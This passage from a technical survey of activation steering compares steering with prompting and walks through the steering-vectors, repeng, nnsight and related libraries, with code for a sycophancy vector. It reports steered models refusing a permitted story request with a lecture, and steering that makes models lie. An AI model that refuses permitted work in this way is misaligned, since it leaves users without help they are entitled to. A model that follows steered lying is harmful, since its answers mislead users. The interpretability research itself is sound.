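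Multiple-choice tests don't measure how steering affects longer text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using vectors from 100 text pairs. They could control topic, sentiment and readability, but multipliers above 2 or below −2 led to repetition and invented facts. Steering generally had a stronger effect than prompting in small models and about the same effect in large ones, but prompting did almost no damage to the text. Combining the two at moderate multipliers gave the best balance between control and text quality.

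In AxBench, a large benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), prompting beat every other method tested, including steering, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning came second. This result is less favourable to steering than the other study's, but the two studies used different tasks, so both results can be true. Prompting is still worth trying first when it can produce the behaviour.

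Results on one model or one type of data may not carry over to others. *Steering off Course* reports that the effectiveness of three steering methods, not including CAA, varied widely across up to 36 models. Tan, Braun and four others complain in a 2024 post, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, that researchers mostly test each new method on datasets made for it. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) use a benchmark of personalised writing to study which traits vectors can express, whether the vectors transfer to other tasks and whether several work together.

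Testing many layers and multipliers and reporting the best result makes a vector look better than it is. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids this. The researchers compute the vector on one set of questions, choose the layer on a second, and pick a multiplier that keeps the loss of general ability within a limit. They fix the vector, layer and multiplier before the final test and don't change them afterward.

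## The same task in steering-vectors, repeng and nnsight

The Python libraries repeng and nnsight can also compute a sycophancy vector and add it to a model. Both need more code than steering-vectors, and repeng can produce quite a different vector from the same data.

In the code below, `pairs` holds multiple-choice contrast pairs like the one about crystals. The model `lm`, its tokenizer `tok` and the tokenized prompt `batch` are the ones from the earlier GPT-2 example. GPT-2 keeps the code short, but a real test of sycophancy needs a chat model. In steering-vectors the task takes three lines:

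```python
vec = train_steering_vector(lm, tok, pairs, layers=[6])
with vec.apply(lm, multiplier=2.0, min_token_index=None, token_indices=[-1]):
    out = lm.generate(**batch, max_new_tokens=40)
```

### repeng

Theia Vogel published repeng in 2024, and some of its code comes from Zou and colleagues' repository for *Representation Engineering*. Vogel calls steering vectors "control vectors".

```python
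from repeng import ControlModel, ControlVector, DatasetEntry

tok.pad_token = tok.eos_token   # GPT-2 has no padding token
data = [DatasetEntry(positive=p, negative=n) for p, n in pairs]
wrapped = ControlModel(lm, [6])
vec = ControlVector.train(wrapped, tok, data)

wrapped.set_control(vec, 16.0)
out = wrapped.generate(**batch, max_new_tokens=40)
wrapped.reset()
```

`ControlModel` replaces the chosen blocks of the original model with wrappers, so the vector also affects `lm.generate()` until `reset()` clears it. `reset()` leaves the wrappers in place, and `unwrap()` removes them. Without a reset before training a second vector, the training texts run through an already steered model.

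The list passed to `ControlModel` sets which layers repeng steers, but repeng trains vectors for layers outside the list too. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, Vogel's introduction to the library on vgel.me, training produces vectors for 31 blocks of Mistral 7B, though only 13 blocks are wrapped. A user can try another layer by unwrapping the model and wrapping it again, without retraining.

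According to the copy of the changelog in Safety CLI's *Repeng*, repeng's default extraction method is `pca_diff`. This method subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in each pair and runs ordinary centred PCA on the differences. It suits multiple-choice pairs poorly, because centring removes the mean difference and can leave little besides the variation in answer letter.

repeng 0.3.1 added `method="pca_center"`, which subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. Like `pca_aggregator()` in steering-vectors, this method keeps what the differences share but can still return a direction that represents the letter. repeng has no built-in option for the mean difference.

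Vogel's own training data has no answer letters. For honesty, the positive text tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the negative text replaces "honest" with "untruthful". Both continue with the same opening words of a simple fact. Centred PCA can work on such pairs if the persona's effect varies in size from pair to pair. For example, centring turns the differences (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0) into (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), which still lie along the right direction.

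A repeng user would therefore do better to write the sycophancy data in this form, with a flattering person and a blunt one. But the resulting vector would partly represent an instruction to flatter, which may differ from the model's own habit of agreeing with users.

The same data can also give a different vector on each run. bamdad traced this to an unseeded random step in scikit-learn's PCA routine. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. bamdad proposed a one-line fix to repeng. Until a release includes it, calling `numpy.random.seed(0)` immediately before training should make the result repeatable.

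Scikit-learn returns principal components with length 1, so the coefficient in `set_control()` is the distance by which repeng moves each activation. If the mean difference had length 8, a multiplier of 2 in steering-vectors would correspond to a coefficient of 16 in repeng. Vogel recommends a coefficient of about 2 for steering 13 layers at once, but the same value at a single layer may do very little. In the honesty example, a coefficient of −2 made the model tell its boss that the sky was green, while −1.5 produced a believable lie about a work event.

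repeng's main advantage is export. The `export_gguf()` method saves a vector in the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. llama.cpp can then apply the vector to quantized models, whose weights take up less memory because they have lower numerical precision. Training doesn't currently work on mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, which send each token through only some of their MLPs.

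### nnsight

nnsight is a general tool for reading and changing values inside a neural network. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025) introduced it together with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs nnsight code on large models hosted elsewhere. The user writes the averaging and the addition by hand:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

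model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2", device_map="auto", dispatch=True)
block = model.transformer.h[6]

def read(text):
    with model.trace(text):
        act = block.output[0][0, -1].save()
    return act.detach()

vec = sum(read(p) - read(n) for p, n in pairs) / len(pairs)

text = "Do crystals have healing powers?"
start = len(model.tokenizer(text).input_ids) - 1
for _ in range(40):
    with model.trace(text):
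        block.output[0][:, start:] += 2.0 * vec
        out = model.output.save()
    text += model.tokenizer.decode(out.logits[0, -1].argmax())
```

nnsight collects the code inside `with model.trace(...)` and runs each step when the model reaches that step's layer, so the code has to mention layers in the order the model runs them. `save()` keeps a value after the block ends.

A GPT-2 block returns a tuple with the activations first, so the code uses `output[0]`. In a model whose blocks return only the activations, `output[0]` would select only the first text's activations in the batch, so the indexing would have to change.

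The loop makes one full pass for every new token, adds the vector from the last prompt token onward and appends the most likely next token. This is slow, but positions are always counted from the start of the text. nnsight also has a `generate()` method, which can use the cache. *Model Steering*, a teaching notebook, uses this method to repeat Turner and colleagues' "Love" and "Hate" experiment. A single call computes the vectors and generates both steered and unsteered completions. The notebook adds the vectors only to the start of the prompt, so one edit in the first pass is enough. CAA requires repeating the edit for every generated token, using nnsight's commands for looping over generation steps.

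Writing everything by hand leaves more room for mistakes. One cell of the notebook takes a vector made for the input of block 1 and adds it after block 8. The cell runs, but its comment reads "This does not work!" Another tries to add a Gemma vector of 2,304 numbers to GPT-2 activations of 768, which raises an error only because the sizes differ. A `SteeringVector` stores its layer numbers, which makes the first mistake less likely.

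In return, the user can change almost anything. One demonstration sets three neurons in the MLP of block 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie". nnsight can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in an internal value would affect the output. It works with any PyTorch model, including ones that don't process language.

To use a model too large for local hardware, the user adds `remote=True` to run the code on NDIF. The loop above would then send 40 separate requests, so `generate()` is the better choice. Access may be a problem. The undated *Remote Execution* guide for lmprobe, another library that uses NDIF, mentions an API key and a restriction to users in the United States.

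### The three libraries compared

Chanin, commenting on LessWrong as chanind, mentioned that his library has a narrow purpose and needs no special wrapper class. Both repeng and nnsight need one. Working without a wrapper is most useful when other software, such as a benchmark program, expects an ordinary Hugging Face model.

| | steering-vectors | repeng | nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping | None, uses temporary hooks | `ControlModel` replaces the chosen blocks | `LanguageModel`, or `NNsight` for other networks |
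| Model coverage | Most Hugging Face decoder-only language models | Hugging Face language models, without training on mixture-of-experts models | Any PyTorch model |
| Built-in extraction | Mean difference (default), PCA, logistic regression, custom functions | Centred PCA (default), `pca_center`, experimental UMAP, sparse autoencoders | None |
| Choice of layer | At training, stored with the vector | At wrapping | Any layer or component |
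| Choice of token | Reads one chosen position, steers all tokens or a selection | Reads the last token, steers all tokens | Any position, written by the user |
| Beyond adding a vector | Ablation and custom operators | Arithmetic on vectors | Any edit to internal values, and gradients |
| Remote or large models | Runs locally | Runs locally, exports to llama.cpp | Runs locally or on NDIF |
| Maintenance | Version 0.12.2 in use in April 2026 | Version 0.4.0, with two PCA bug reports from bamdad | Version 0.8.4, developed by a team that began at Northeastern University |

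The closest speed test measured the extraction of activations, not steering. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test that generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B while saving one layer's activations for every token. Its tool was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face Transformers, which steering-vectors and repeng run on, and 10.6 times as fast as a version of nnsight built on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. By these figures, plain Transformers was about 1.3 times as fast as that version of nnsight, but the test didn't cover the ordinary version used above.

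### Ready-made data and testing

*Dialz* criticises repeng and steering-vectors for automating the construction of vectors without providing datasets, scoring or visualisation. The criticism is accurate, but the lack of scoring matters least, because a user can score a text by taking the dot product of its activations with the vector. Making up for the missing datasets takes much more work, because the user needs good contrast pairs.

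Dialz can load a sycophancy dataset from the CAA work by name, or generate pairs from two contrasting phrases. The rest of its interface closely resembles repeng's, with a `SteeringModel` wrapper and a `set_control()` method. It also defaults to PCA, but `method="mean_diff"` selects the mean difference, which is safer if the pairs end in answer letters. Dialz can colour each token of a text by how closely its activation matches the vector, so a user can see whether a supposed sycophancy vector matches flattery or something else.

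The Dialz paper tests steering on 150 prompts meant to bring out stereotypes in Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10. For race, the average fell from 7.1 to 5.0 when the prompt asked for fairness, and to 2.2 with steering. For gender, the difference was much smaller, with averages of 4.5 for prompting and 4.3 for steering. These ratings don't measure whether the answers were useful. In the paper's opening example, the user asks for a story about a stereotypical Black man, and the steered model gives a short lecture instead. Refusals like this would presumably get good scores.

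*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research toolkit with which users can change the prompt, the weights, the activations or the way the model chooses its output, and combine several methods in one pipeline. For CAA, the user supplies the contrast pairs, a layer and a multiplier, then calls `steer()` and `generate()`.

The sycophancy example uses Llama 2 7B Chat and a question from a user who claims to be a renowned language researcher. The unsteered model agrees with the user. With a multiplier of −10 at layer 15, it replies that it has no personal opinions and that there is no global consensus. The quoted part of that answer chooses neither option, so the vector may have made the model more evasive without making it more likely to disagree.

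The toolkit's benchmark tools are probably more useful than this example. A user can define a task once, run several methods on it and vary their settings automatically. Miehling and colleagues used the tools to test a method that increases the model's attention to the instructions in a prompt. They tried strengths from 5 to 30 on a small Qwen model and got the best results at about 10 to 15. Above that range, the model followed instructions less well and its answers got worse.

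saklas, a newer library, includes a ready-made sycophantic-to-blunt direction, which it computes for each model from 45 generated pairs. Since version 2.1 it has used the mean difference by default instead of PCA, citing Im and Li. Its ablation option replaces the part of an activation along the vector with a baseline average, which avoids treating zero as neutral.

### Choosing a tool

For CAA on a Hugging Face model, steering-vectors is the simplest choice, because it uses the mean difference by default and the model stays an ordinary Hugging Face object. nnsight is better when the vector is only the start of an experiment, such as finding out which attention heads carry its effect to later layers. It is also the only one of the three libraries with access to hosted models. AI Steerability 360 suits someone who hasn't yet decided to use steering, since it can test prompting and fine-tuning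 on the same task.

repeng is the natural choice for running a steered model in llama.cpp, but the vector doesn't have to come from its PCA. A `ControlVector` stores its directions as a dictionary from layer numbers to arrays. A user should therefore be able to compute a mean difference with steering-vectors, convert it to an array, put it in a `ControlVector` and export that. The coefficient would then scale the vector's original length, as the multiplier does in steering-vectors.
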